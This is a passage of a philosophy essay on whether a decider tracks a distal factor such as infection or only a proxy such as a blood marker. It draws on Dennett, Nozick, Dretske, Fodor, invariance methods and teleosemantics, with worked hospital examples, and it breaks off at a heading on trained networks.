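Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses a soft-drink machine to argue that the question may have no answer. When a US quarter goes into the machine, its coin-accepting device, the "two-bitser", enters a state Dennett calls Q. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and the laws of physics explain this as well as they explain its response to quarters. According to Dennett, only the intentions of the people who design, own and use the device make it a detector of quarters that sometimes errs, rather than an unerring detector of quarters-or-discs.

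Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 had the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine accepts them without adjustment, but in Panama a US quarter counts as the fake, so what counts as an error has changed even though the machine works exactly as before.

Dennett then asks what the state means the first time the machine accepts a Panamanian coin. If a local drinks company chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, he says, the state correctly registers one. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, though this would change as soon as someone saw a use for it. He doesn't think a closer look at the mechanism would reveal a further answer.

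Most of Dennett's opponents, including Fodor and John Searle, would accept all this for a vending machine but not for a person, since they think machines have only the meanings people give them. Suppose Jones travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. These opponents would say that when Jones sees one, there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes he sees a horse or rightly believes he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it.

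Dennett disagrees. In his example, you want to hibernate until 2401, so you build a robot to protect you and find its own energy. It has to plan, learn from its errors and bargain with other robots. He argues that if the robot's states have only the meaning they derive from your purposes, then the meaning of our own states is derived too, because natural selection built us as machines for preserving genes. We can say what a state means when its purpose is clear, but when more than one interpretation has good support, he writes, "there is no fact of the matter".

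Dennett applies this to language as well. Suppose people who know no chemistry use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. If they call acetylene "glug", have they made a mistake? Dennett thinks the meaning of their belief is indeterminate if nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours "methane" over the broader "gaseous hydrocarbon".

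This threatens the line more seriously than the regress argument does, and in a different way. The regress argument concludes that every decider tracks proxies, which implies that there is a fact about what each decider tracks. If Dennett is right, a doctor's state might not determine whether it tracks the infection or the marker, and the sceptic would have no more right to say it tracks the marker than anyone else has to say it tracks the infection.

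Dennett also doesn't think that we should always prefer the nearest or most cautious reading of a signal. Many animals have brain circuits that respond to patterns with vertical symmetry. If we said that these circuits signal only "symmetry on the retina", they would hardly ever be wrong. But Dennett cites Valentino Braitenberg's suggestion that, before there were buildings and bridges, almost the only things with such symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. On this reading, the signal means roughly "someone is looking at you", which explains why a fish prepares to flee. Dennett thinks the richer reading is legitimate because it fits what the circuit is for, though he doubts that it can be made perfectly precise. He disagrees with many defenders of teleosemantics about how far an appeal to function can settle such cases.

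### Tracking a factor by means of a proxy

The simplest reply to the regress argument is to reject premise 4. Tracking infection *by means of* a marker differs from tracking the marker. A person who watches a football match on television follows the game by means of changing patches of light, and it would be strange to conclude that the person follows only the light. A technician checking the same screen for faulty pixels does follow the light, though the same light reaches both of them. Premises 1 to 3 describe how a fact reaches a decider, but they do not show that the decider must be tracking the last step in that process.

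Premise 4 also proves too much. The doctor learns about the marker from a printed report, and that information passes through the retina and the optic nerve. By premise 4, the doctor can track neither the infection nor the marker, only the last event in the nervous system before the verdict. A sceptic who says that doctors track blood markers instead of infections would have to give up both halves of the claim.

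The sceptic can fairly ask what makes it true that one doctor tracks the infection through the marker while another tracks only the marker. Rejecting premise 4 shows only that a chain of intermediate causes is compatible with both, so any explanation of the difference must come from the other three answers.

The mathematical result does not show that attempts to draw the line must fail. Roche and Sober's inequality covers theories based only on probabilities and causal order, and they say they are not convinced that an adequate theory should be of this kind. They do not rule out the purely probabilistic approach either, since the odd variant shows that it can handle both of the original problems. The result does not cover a theory that also takes into account what a state is for, or what the decider does on learning that the marker has become unreliable.

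Probabilities may still help us discover what a state is about, even if they do not determine it. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, separate the question of what makes a state mean "dog" from the question of what counts as evidence that it does. They address the second with the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical rule that rewards a model for fitting the data but penalises it for complexity. A simple model on which an animal sometimes has false beliefs can be expected to predict better than a complicated one on which it never does, and they argue that this solves the evidential versions of both problems. Their argument does not refute the regress argument, which concerns the first question, but it removes one reason to think that we could never have grounds to attribute a belief about anything beyond the retina.

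The inequality also assumes that a single proximal cause screens off the factor, as the marker screens off the infection for a doctor who looks at nothing else. If the doctor can also use a culture, a scan and the patient's account, no single signal has to screen off the infection.

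## The view that tracking is robustness across a range of counterfactuals

On the second of the four answers, tracking infection is just continuing to judge it correctly as circumstances change, so nothing more inside the doctor is needed to turn matching infection into responding to it. A doctor who can draw on several tests may still judge infection correctly when one of them fails, but a doctor who tracks only the marker will start making mistakes when the marker stops matching infection.

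### The definition

Let R be a set of situations, each a setting, such as a hospital during one winter, that supplies many cases. Let *e*, the tolerance, be the largest share of wrong verdicts we will accept. A decider tracks F over R, with tolerance *e*, when its verdicts agree with F at a rate of at least 1 − *e* in every situation in R. The reduction is the claim that genuine tracking is nothing more than this.

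The condition has to hold "in every situation" because otherwise a large number of easy cases could hide a failure. Suppose the first hospital admitted 10,000 patients and the second only 1,000. The doctor who goes by the marker would be right about 9,900 + 647 = 10,547 of the 11,000 patients, or almost 96%, and would pass a pooled test with a tolerance of 0.05. But the doctor would still be wrong about more than a third of the patients at the second hospital.

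The doctor who never prescribes is right 70% of the time at either hospital, and so would count as tracking infection under this definition if the tolerance were 0.3. A smaller tolerance would exclude the doctor, as would widening R to include a ward where every patient has a bacterial infection, because the rate of agreement there would be zero.

A decider that tracks F over R also tracks it over any part of R, so adding situations can only make tracking harder.

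### Three nested ranges

With a tolerance of 0.05, we can compare three nested ranges. The narrowest contains only the first hospital. The next adds the second hospital, with its viral illness. The widest adds a case in which somebody contaminates the first hospital's laboratory supplies so that every patient's marker comes out positive.

We can compare the doctor who goes by the marker with a system that prescribes only if the marker is positive and a second test finds bacterial DNA. We'll assume the second test detects 98% of infections and gives a false alarm for 2% of uninfected patients in all three situations, and that its errors are independent of the marker's. At the second hospital, the DNA test confirms about 291 of the 297 infected patients with a positive marker, and wrongly confirms only 7 of the 350 uninfected ones. The system is therefore right about 984 patients, made up of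 the 291 infected patients it prescribes for and the 693 uninfected patients it doesn't.

| Situation | Marker-reader's agreement with infection | Two-test system's agreement with infection | Two-test system's agreement with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Viral illness | 64.7% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| Tampering | 30.0% | 98.0% | 30.8% |

The two deciders are almost equally accurate at the first hospital, but the marker-reader tracks infection over only the narrowest range, while the two-test system tracks it over all three. The last column shows that the two-test system does not track the marker over the wider ranges, even though it never prescribes without a positive marker.

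The system's success depends on the kind of tampering. If the contaminated supplies made every marker negative, the system would treat nobody and would be right about only 70% of patients. If the system had a third test as good as the DNA test and followed the majority of the three, it would be right about at least 97% of patients whichever way the marker failed.

Extra tests help only if they fail in different ways. If a clerk mixed up all the patients' labels, each set of results would belong to a random patient, and the two-test system would be right only about 58% of the time. Adding a fourth or fifth test on the same mislabelled samples would not help.

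### Nozick's conditions

The idea that tracking depends on what would have happened is best known from epistemology. Becker and Black, introducing a volume on the subject, trace it to Fred Dretske's work in 1971 and Alvin Goldman's in 1976, but associate it most closely with Nozick, whose account appeared in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In an abridged version of the chapter in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, Nozick (1988) explains why knowledge requires both of his counterfactual conditions, that a person would not hold the belief if it were false and would hold it if it were true.

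Nozick imagines a man floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is in a tank. The belief is true, and the fact that he is in the tank is part of its cause. He also would not believe it if he were outside the tank. But the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief, so he might have been in the tank and not believed it. His belief therefore fails the second condition, and Nozick concludes that the man does not know where he is. The case suggests that a fact can cause a belief without the believer tracking it.

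Both conditions concern only situations fairly close to the actual one. In an example that Nozick takes from the philosopher Gail Stine, Henry drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché barns that would fool him, he does not know that it is a barn, because he might well have been looking at a fake. Having fakes only in another country would not undermine his knowledge. Likewise, an outbreak of the viral illness in the same town threatens what a doctor knows from the marker, but an outbreak on a remote island does not.

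*Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann 2008) notes that Nozick's conditions also apply relative to a method of forming beliefs. Suppose a doctor relies on a culture, but would have used the marker if the culture had been late. To test whether the doctor's belief tracks infection, we ask what the culture would have shown if the patient had been uninfected, and ignore the marker.

The reduction keeps Nozick's counterfactuals, but it compares many verdicts and tolerates a fixed rate of error, whereas he applies his conditions to a single belief. We also have to state which alternatives count, instead of letting their closeness to the actual world determine this as Nozick does, so a remote possibility like the tampering counts if we include it in R.

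### Lawful connections

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) applies a similar idea to physical signals. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its room because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. It carries no information about another room that happens to be at the same temperature. Two things can agree perfectly by coincidence, so Dretske requires a lawful connection that would also hold in other circumstances.

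His example of the spheres closely resembles the problem of excellent proxies. Suppose that every sphere in some area is plastic by accident. A brain state might then depend on an object's being a sphere without depending in the same way on its being plastic, although the two properties always occur together. We can express this on the reduction by including wooden spheres and plastic cubes in R. If the state still occurs for the wooden spheres but not for the plastic cubes, it tracks shape.

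Dretske's standard is stricter than the reduction's. He says a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes this certain. At the first hospital, a positive marker makes infection about 98% probable, so by his definition it does not carry the information that a patient is infected. One of his reasons is that information should not be lost when it is passed along a chain. Suppose the threshold were 90% instead of certainty. If C makes B 91% probable and B makes A 91% probable, C may make A less than 90% probable, so information could be lost even though every link met the threshold.

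If we allow a tolerance, we accept some of this loss, but we can bound it. Suppose a doctor's verdicts disagree with the marker in at most 2% of cases, and the marker disagrees with infection in at most 3%. A verdict can disagree with infection only if at least one of these links fails, so the verdicts disagree with infection in at most 5% of cases. These limits add up with each link, so a long chain needs very reliable links to guarantee a low total.

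### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's theory of content also relies on counterfactuals. It holds that a symbol means "dog" if other things cause it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories adds that this dependence must hold at a single time, so that breaking the link from dogs to the symbol would break the other links at once. This excludes dependence that comes only from past learning. For example, a dog that salivates at food can learn to salivate at a bell. The bell would never have had this effect if food had not, but salivating is not a thought about food.

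The doctor who goes by the marker fails Fodor's test for infection. If bacteria stopped raising the marker, the virus at the second hospital would still raise it and the doctor would still prescribe. The virus therefore triggers prescriptions independently of whether infection does. Under the reduction, this doctor also doesn't track infection over the wider ranges, but because the rate of agreement at the second hospital is low.

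The two theories give different results for things that nobody can distinguish. Jade consists of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. If jadeite had stopped causing someone's "jade" symbol at that time, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. The dependence ran both ways, so under Fodor's conditions the symbol can mean neither jadeite nor nephrite. According to the encyclopedia, it cannot mean jade either, because breaking the link from either mineral would also break the link from jade. The reduction gives a simpler result. Over a range containing both minerals, the person's verdicts agree with the presence of jade, but not with the presence of jadeite alone.

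### Cues and environments

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) considers the contrast between one cue and many in terms of evolution. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, explains that Sterelny starts with "detection systems", which link one cue to one response. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. This way of avoiding being eaten takes few resources, but other animals can exploit such systems. Some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, and predators attract them by producing the same sequence.

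Sterelny calls an environment transparent if simple cues reliably correspond to what matters to the animal, translucent if the correspondence is complicated, and hostile if other organisms benefit from misleading the animal. Robust tracking combines several cues to cope with translucent and hostile environments. For example, cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers. A warbler deciding whether to reject an egg is sensitive to the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. Sterelny expects natural selection to favour such a system only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the burden of building and running it.

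Sterelny's term describes how an animal gets its information, whereas the reduction concerns only how well the animal's verdicts agree with the factor. If R contains only transparent environments, an animal that uses one cue can satisfy the definition as well as a warbler does. Using several cues is a common way to stay accurate over a wider range, but the definition doesn't require it.

### Invariance under intervention

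Another source is the study of causation. An intervention changes one thing in a way that can affect the outcome only through that thing. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that a causal relationship is one that continues to hold under some range of interventions, and that the wider the range, the more invariant the relationship. If we intervene on the marker by injecting it into a healthy volunteer, a doctor who then prescribes antibiotics is responding to the marker.

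Karen Neander uses counterfactuals of this kind to determine which property an animal responds to. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* describes her example of the midbrain cells that fire when a toad sees a worm. The cells also fire when the toad sees a moving strip of cardboard of the right shape, but not when it sees food without the right shape and motion. Neander concludes that they respond to a small, elongated object moving along its length, and not to food as such.

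Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned invariance into a statistical method in 2016. They use data from several environments to look for sets of variables whose relationship to an outcome is the same in every environment. If the differences between environments do not act directly on the outcome, the full set of its direct causes will pass this test. Variables that appear in every passing set are then good candidates for causes.

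Suppose we apply this test to antibiotics, assuming as before that all and only infected patients would benefit from them. Among infected patients, the proportion who would benefit is 100% at both hospitals. Among patients with a positive marker, it is about 98% at the first hospital and 46% at the second, so only infection passes the test. But a researcher with data from ten hospitals that all resembled the first would have found the marker's proportion almost constant too. The method needs environments that differ in how reliably the proxy indicates the factor, and more data from similar environments will not provide them.

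The same problem arises in machine learning. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, describes a classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels using pictures that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier learns to label green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, and memorises the few exceptions. It makes no errors on the training pictures, but it misclassifies new pictures of cows on beaches, because the background was an excellent proxy for the animal only within the narrower range of pictures used in training.

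Lopez-Paz argues that we should judge whether a statement is true by whether it remains invariant across relevant changes of environment, rather than by its probability under a single set of data. He draws on a later book by Nozick, *Invariances* (2001), which holds that objective facts are those that stay the same under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for instance, an object's length depends on how the observer is moving, but the interval between two events in space and time does not. Nozick also warns about excellent proxies in science. Newton's theory is false but predicts well wherever its results nearly match those of relativity, and our current theories may succeed for a similar reason.

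Wide agreement can come with less detail. Nozick distinguishes a description's breadth, the range of possible worlds it applies to, from its depth, how much it tells us about the actual things it describes. In Lopez-Paz's example, most cyclists cannot draw a bicycle accurately, but they can predict how it will behave at different speeds, in different weather and with different loads. This suggests that a decider could track a factor over a very wide range while representing little about it.

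Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing modelled, and supports reliable prediction. Understanding comes in degrees, and is greater when a compact model predicts successfully across a wide range of conditions. A system that has only memorised its training examples has no understanding, because it has not compressed the regularities behind them. The view that tracking is robustness across a range R of counterfactuals places no such condition on the decider's internals. On this view, two systems that give the same verdicts throughout R track the same factors over R, even if one uses a compact model and the other an enormous table of answers. Some philosophers will regard this as a counterexample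 to the view, but a defender can reply that tracking and understanding are different.

### The answer to the regress

The regress argument relied on the premise that a decider that responds to a fact only through a proxy tracks the proxy and not the fact. If the reduction is correct, this premise is false. The two-test system responds to infection only through test results, but it still counts as tracking infection over all three ranges because its verdicts agree with infection in every situation, whatever lies between them.

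The sceptic also asked what makes one doctor track infection through the marker while another tracks only the marker. According to the reduction, the difference is that their verdicts would differ somewhere in R. If one doctor would stop trusting the marker during the viral outbreak and the other would not, they differ in what they track, even if both spend their whole careers at the first hospital and prescribe for the same patients. Two doctors who would give the same verdicts throughout R track the same thing over that range.

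The definition allows a decider to track more than one thing. Over the narrowest range, the marker-reader's verdicts agree with infection 99% of the time and with the marker 100% of the time, so this doctor tracks both. The sceptic may be right that every decider tracks some nearby signal, but a decider could still track something further away as well.

An occasional mistake also doesn't show that a decider tracks something else. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out that if a belief's content is whatever it is positively correlated with, false beliefs are possible, because a positive correlation need not be perfect. The reduction likewise allows the two-test system to be wrong about up to 5% of patients in each situation.

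The regress argument is right that if R contained every possible situation, no decider that depended on signals could track any distant fact, however many tests it used. Suppose that certain signals lead a decider to the verdict "infected". If those signals could occur without an infection, there is a possible situation in which they always do, and there the verdict is always wrong. Nozick accepts the corresponding result for knowledge. Somebody in a tank with a perfectly simulated life would still believe that he was not in a tank, so Nozick concludes that none of us knows that we are not in one. But he thinks you can know that you are reading a page, because if you weren't reading, you would be doing something else nearby, not floating in a tank.

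The view therefore has to limit the range. A sceptic may object that this merely excludes the cases in which deciders fail, so it matters who chooses R and on what grounds.

### Several channels

The reduction explains how a decider can track both infection and the signals it relies on. A stronger reply to the sceptic would show that, across a wide enough range of counterfactuals, infection is the *only* thing that consistently varies with the decider's state. Dretske argued for something like this in 1986, and Garson defends the argument.

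Some bacteria contain a tiny magnet that guides them towards magnetic north. Dretske says that because such a bacterium has only one way of detecting north, there is no principled reason to claim that its inner state is about north instead of the pull on its magnet. But an animal might detect a snake by an image on its retina or a rattle in its ears, either of which is enough to cause the same inner state. Because the image and the rattle produce that state equally well, it is about the snake they have in common rather than either one in particular.

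The second channel can use the same sense as the first, because one sense can pick up several signs of the same thing. A doctor looking at a patient, for example, might notice both a rash and a swelling. Many different inputs must lead to a single state that controls what the animal does.

Dan Lloyd developed a related theory, which Aizawa sets out and criticises in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (1994). Lloyd imagines a simple device called Squint, which has to move towards light. It has two light detectors with overlapping fields of view, and it moves only if both fire at once. Each detector sometimes misfires in the dark, independently of the other. If each misfired on one occasion in 50, both would misfire on only one in 2,500. Two unreliable channels can therefore produce a fairly reliable state, as with the two tests for infection.

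Squint would also move if there were two lights, one in each detector's field of view but neither in the overlap. Lloyd says its state still represents a single light in the overlap, because states can represent only natural events and a pair of unrelated lights is an artificial combination. He adds that a single light will usually be the more probable cause. Aizawa argues that Lloyd's conditions are too weak and assign some states the wrong content. Lloyd's appeal to natural events is also a concession that the channels alone do not rule out the pair of lights.

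### Perceptual constancy

Human and animal perception is a more familiar example of many inputs leading to one result. As a tennis ball flies towards you, its image on your retina grows rapidly, but the ball seems to stay about the same size. A sheet of white paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room, although it sends far more light to the eye in sunlight. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy.

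Constancy is difficult to achieve because different objects can send the same light to the eye. Ignoring any effect of the air, the amount of light that reaches the eye depends on the amount falling on a surface multiplied by the proportion the surface reflects. White paper that reflects 80% of 100 units of light sends 80 units to the eye, and so does grey paper that reflects 20% of 400 units. The visual system can't identify the paper from that amount alone, so it has to use other information from the scene.

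Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses constancy to explain how perception can be about external objects rather than light or retinal images. Balthazar quotes his example of a toad looking at an elongated object 1 cm high. The same cells in the toad's brain respond whether the object is far away and takes up 2° of the visual field or is close and takes up 32°. Schulte argues that the object is present whenever these cells respond normally, but no single pattern on the retina is present every time.

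Schulte adds two conditions. When several things are normally present, the state represents the most natural of them, the one that requires the least disjunctive description. If several are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate. Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that catch red insects because they need the potassium. The insect's colour and its potassium content are equally natural candidates, so on his account the toad's state represents the colour, which is the more immediate cause.

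Garson objects that constancy is only one way of meeting Dretske's more general requirement. Constancy mechanisms normally operate within a single sense, whereas Dretske allowed one state to respond to sight, sound and touch. Garson thinks Schulte's argument for constancy supports Dretske's requirement equally well, and so gives no reason to prefer constancy. He considers the reply that Schulte wants to explain only perception, but thinks that covering more counts in a theory's favour. Garson also thinks the red insects raise only the question of which of the insect's properties the toad's state represents, which is not the distality problem.

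In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms fail and defends his solution against the Dretskean alternative. Both solutions describe how an inner state can continue to correspond to an object while the signals from it change, and this matters more for the reduction than the choice between them.

Balthazar adds a case that separates the reduction from theories based on evolutionary history. Suppose a species has a visual system capable of constancy, but its ancestors always lived in unchanging light, so each kind of object always produced the same pattern on the retina. Schulte cannot exclude the pattern by appealing to normal causes, because it was present whenever the object was. The reduction excludes it because R may include changes in light that never happened. If the animals would have responded correctly in different light, they already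 track the objects across those changes. Balthazar regards this as a minor problem for Schulte. His main objection is that some features of the incoming stimulation may remain constant even when the light varies.

### The open-ended disjunction

Even if no single signal is present every time, at least one signal from a complete list will be. We could list every retinal pattern that triggers the toad's state, and the state would agree perfectly with the disjunction "this pattern, or that one, or that one". We don't need a long list for the two-test system, because its verdicts agree with "both tests positive" in 100% of cases in all three situations, and with infection in at most 99.1%.

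If a decider tracked only the fact that its verdicts agreed with best, it would always track the signals or something tied with them, because no fact would ever agree with its verdicts better than the signals do. Roche and Sober found the same obstacle for theories based on the strongest statistical connection. The reduction avoids it by allowing the decider to track both infection and the combined test result, but then we have no reason to say that the decider is *really* responding to infection.

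Dretske's answer was that some animals can learn new signs. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and later learns to recognise their smell. Any list of the signals that trigger its "snake" state becomes incomplete when the rat learns a new one, and another rat may learn different signals. If R includes different possible histories of learning, the state can covary with snakes across all of R, but not with any fixed list of signals.

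The same would be true of a hospital that regularly checked its tests against later outcomes. In January it might rely on the marker and the DNA test. If the viral illness arrived in March, it might drop the marker and add a scan. By June a different combination of tests would trigger prescriptions, but the prescriptions would still agree with infection.

A critic can include learning in the list, with a description like "the marker and DNA test if the hospital has one history, or the DNA test and scan if it has another". Given enough detail, such a description will match every verdict the hospital would ever give, because it is only a complete record of which signals lead to which verdicts under which histories. Agreement alone therefore cannot rule it out.

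But this description is much less useful than "infection". Suppose a manufacturer introduces a new breath test that detects bacterial infections very accurately. Someone who knows that the hospital's verdicts track infection across different histories of learning can predict that it will probably adopt the test. They couldn't predict this from the list of histories seen so far, because the breath test isn't on it. The critic could add the test to the list, but only after working out what the hospital would do, most easily by asking whether the test indicates infection. This is a good reason to prefer the simpler description, though it concerns explanation and prediction, and goes beyond rates of agreement.

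Schulte excludes the disjunction by requiring the most natural content. Garson agrees with the result but calls the condition ad hoc because it doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content. He argues that Dretske, by contrast, merely points out that some animals can form new associations, and that the problem does not arise for them. Garson accepts that Dretske was wrong to suggest that a state has one content at a given time and another over the long run. In Garson's view, the learning mechanism has the function of producing the "snake" state in response to whatever signals it recruits, so a finite list of signals never gives the content, even at a single moment. This makes the argument depend on functions as well as counterfactuals. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show how a state could misrepresent something.

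Dretske's argument also doesn't cover deciders that cannot learn. The two-test system will always follow the results of the same two tests. If someone tampered with both tests, its verdicts would still match the results but would no longer match infection. The system tracks both infection and its test results over the three original ranges, but only the test results over a range that includes tampering with both tests.

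## The view that function and history draw the line

Teleosemantics offers a way to decide whether the two-test system is responding to infection or to its test results, based on what its inner states are for. On this view, an inner state's function is whatever that state or its predecessors did that explains why such states still exist.

### From hearts to inner states

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the dominant explanation, the selected-effects theory of functions. Animals still have hearts because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. The thumping was a by-product. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

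Teleosemantics treats misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction. In a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories takes from Ruth Millikan, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others, which then dive for cover. Suppose a predator is present for only 20 of every 100 splashes. The splash still means danger, because the 20 dives that saved beavers explain why beavers still splash and dive, while the other 80 only wasted some energy. So a signal can be wrong most of the time and keep its meaning. Dretske's account of information required a signal to make a fact certain, but Millikan's theory requires only that the signal and the fact went together often enough for the animals to benefit.

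Nicholas Shea's theory, as set out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025), holds that such functions can come from natural selection, from learning by feedback, or from a behaviour's contribution to an individual's persistence. A doctor at the first hospital might have learned the rule "positive marker, antibiotics" by trying various rules and keeping this one because patients treated that way tended to recover. Of the 304 patients with a positive marker, the drug helped only the 297 who had an infection. Infection therefore explains the rule's success, and the doctor's inner state is false in the other 7 cases. The disjunctive reading would make the state true in those 7 cases, but they contributed nothing to the success that led the doctor to keep the rule.

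A second doctor could have learned the same rule from an examiner who gave credit for following the marker and never asked what happened to the patients. This doctor's state has the function of matching the marker, and it is true in all 304 cases. The two doctors prescribe for the same patients, but the difference in their histories gives the sceptic an answer to what makes it true that only one of them responds to infection.

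The historical view also gives a different answer from the reduction. If the first doctor moves to the second hospital and keeps following the marker, the doctor will be wrong about 353 patients in 1,000. According to the reduction, the doctor does not track infection over a range that includes both hospitals, whereas according to the historical view, the doctor's state still has the function of responding to infection but now performs it badly.

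### Millikan and Neander on the frog

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches a fly. Millikan and Karen Neander both explain content by past selection, but they disagree about the content of the brain state that triggers the snap.

Millikan separates the system that produces a state from the system that uses it, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery that moves the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's function is to get food into the frog. The state's content is whatever the state had to correspond to for the snap to work on the occasions when ancestral frogs fed themselves this way. That was food, so the state means that there is food in that place.

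Neander looks at what the visual system has the function of responding to. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. Frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured that sensitivity. Selection favoured responding to a certain look, because things with that look were often nutritious. On her theory, the frog's visual state means that something small, dark and moving is there.

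| What sets off the state | Millikan's content: food | Neander's content: something small, dark and moving |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True |
| A small dark pellet rolling past | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | False | False |

Neander's theory still allows for error, as the last row shows. Frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch a hand or even their own limbs. Neander argues that the contents her theory assigns fit the science of vision, which explains how animals detect the surface features of objects before anything deeper. Millikan's supporters can point out that an object's darkness and motion don't nourish the frog.

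Paul Pietroski's invented animals, the kimu, sharpen the disagreement. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Neander's theory, the state represents only red. On Millikan's, it means that the place is free of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and replies that we must distinguish the properties an animal represents from those that cause its states, since otherwise no tortoise could represent food, whose nutritional value is invisible.

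For the kimu, red is a proxy for safety that would fail if someone moved a red flag. On Millikan's theory, a decider can therefore represent a factor even if the decider's success depends entirely on a fragile proxy. The kimu's history can explain why they respond to red without showing that they would cope with even a slight change.

The two theories can agree about some proxies. An infection raises the marker, and the marker triggers the doctor's state, so infection is one of the state's causes. On Neander's rule for such chains, a state represents the more distant cause if selection favoured responding to the nearer cause as a means of responding to the distant one, and not the reverse. She offers her theory only for perception, but if we extend it to the first doctor, the content is infection, as it is for Millikan. The frog's case differs because a fly's nutritional value does not cause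 its dark colour. Similarly, a repayment next year cannot cause a credit score today, so a lender's state could represent future repayment on Millikan's theory but not on an extended version of Neander's. Whether the theories agree therefore depends largely on whether the factor causes the proxy or is merely correlated with it.

### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober drew a distinction that both theories need. He described a toy containing balls of several sizes, each size a different colour. The balls fall through perforated layers, and only the smallest fit through every hole. All the smallest balls are green, so only green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because the balls passed through due to their size. Similarly, there was selection of hearts that thump, but selection for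 pumping.

Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot distinguish properties that always occur together. Suppose that, where frogs live, all flies are small, dark moving things and all small, dark moving things are flies. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, so did snapping at small, dark moving things. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) puts the objection, the two functions then seem identical from a biological point of view. We could describe the frog's detector as having either function. Fodor concluded that its content would depend on our choice of description, although teleosemantics was supposed to find content in nature, independent of anyone's choice.

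The problem of the excellent proxy is clearest when the proxy is perfect. If the marker had matched infection in every case a doctor ever treated, every success with an infected patient would also have been a success with a marker-positive patient.

The usual reply is that only one of the two properties caused the success. Colour and size are perfectly correlated in Sober's toy, but a large green ball would not have passed through the holes, and a small red one would have. Williams reports that Shea applies this reply to the frog. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at little black flying things because they tended to be flies or nutritious objects, so a frog that catches something else has failed. The same reasoning applies to the doctor. The antibiotics worked by killing bacteria, however well the marker agreed with infection, so a drug company could have lowered every patient's marker without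 curing anyone.

I think this reply succeeds against the claim that perfect agreement between two properties leaves no basis for choosing between them. Causal explanations can distinguish properties that in fact always occur together, and scientists rely on this when they work out which of two features is responsible for an effect. But the reply uses counterfactuals about red balls and altered markers, so history alone does not draw the line. Like the reduction, the historical view relies on counterfactuals, but about the causes of past success rather than the decider's future verdicts.

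A further difficulty remains even if the properties sometimes occur separately. Selection usually works through a chain of effects, several of which help to explain why a trait spread. Neander's example is a population of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake. This let them move to higher ground with richer pasture, which improved their health and so their chances of reproducing. Every step contributed, so every step seems to belong to the function. Similarly, the fly's look made the frog snap and its nutrients fed the frog, and the frog would have starved if either had been missing. It is therefore too simple to say that only one of these properties caused the frog's success.

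Millikan and Neander each pick out one part of the chain, but other philosophers combine the parts or refuse to choose. Nicholas Agar says the frog's state has the content "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez says the content is "fly", because belonging to that natural kind explains why the look and the nutrients go together. Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's state has no fully determinate content, compares this to ordinary vagueness, and argues that the indeterminacy need not spread to human beliefs. The doctor's case is easier than the frog's because the question is whether a state is about a cause or its effect, and the drug acts on only one of them.

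### Applying the view to trained networks

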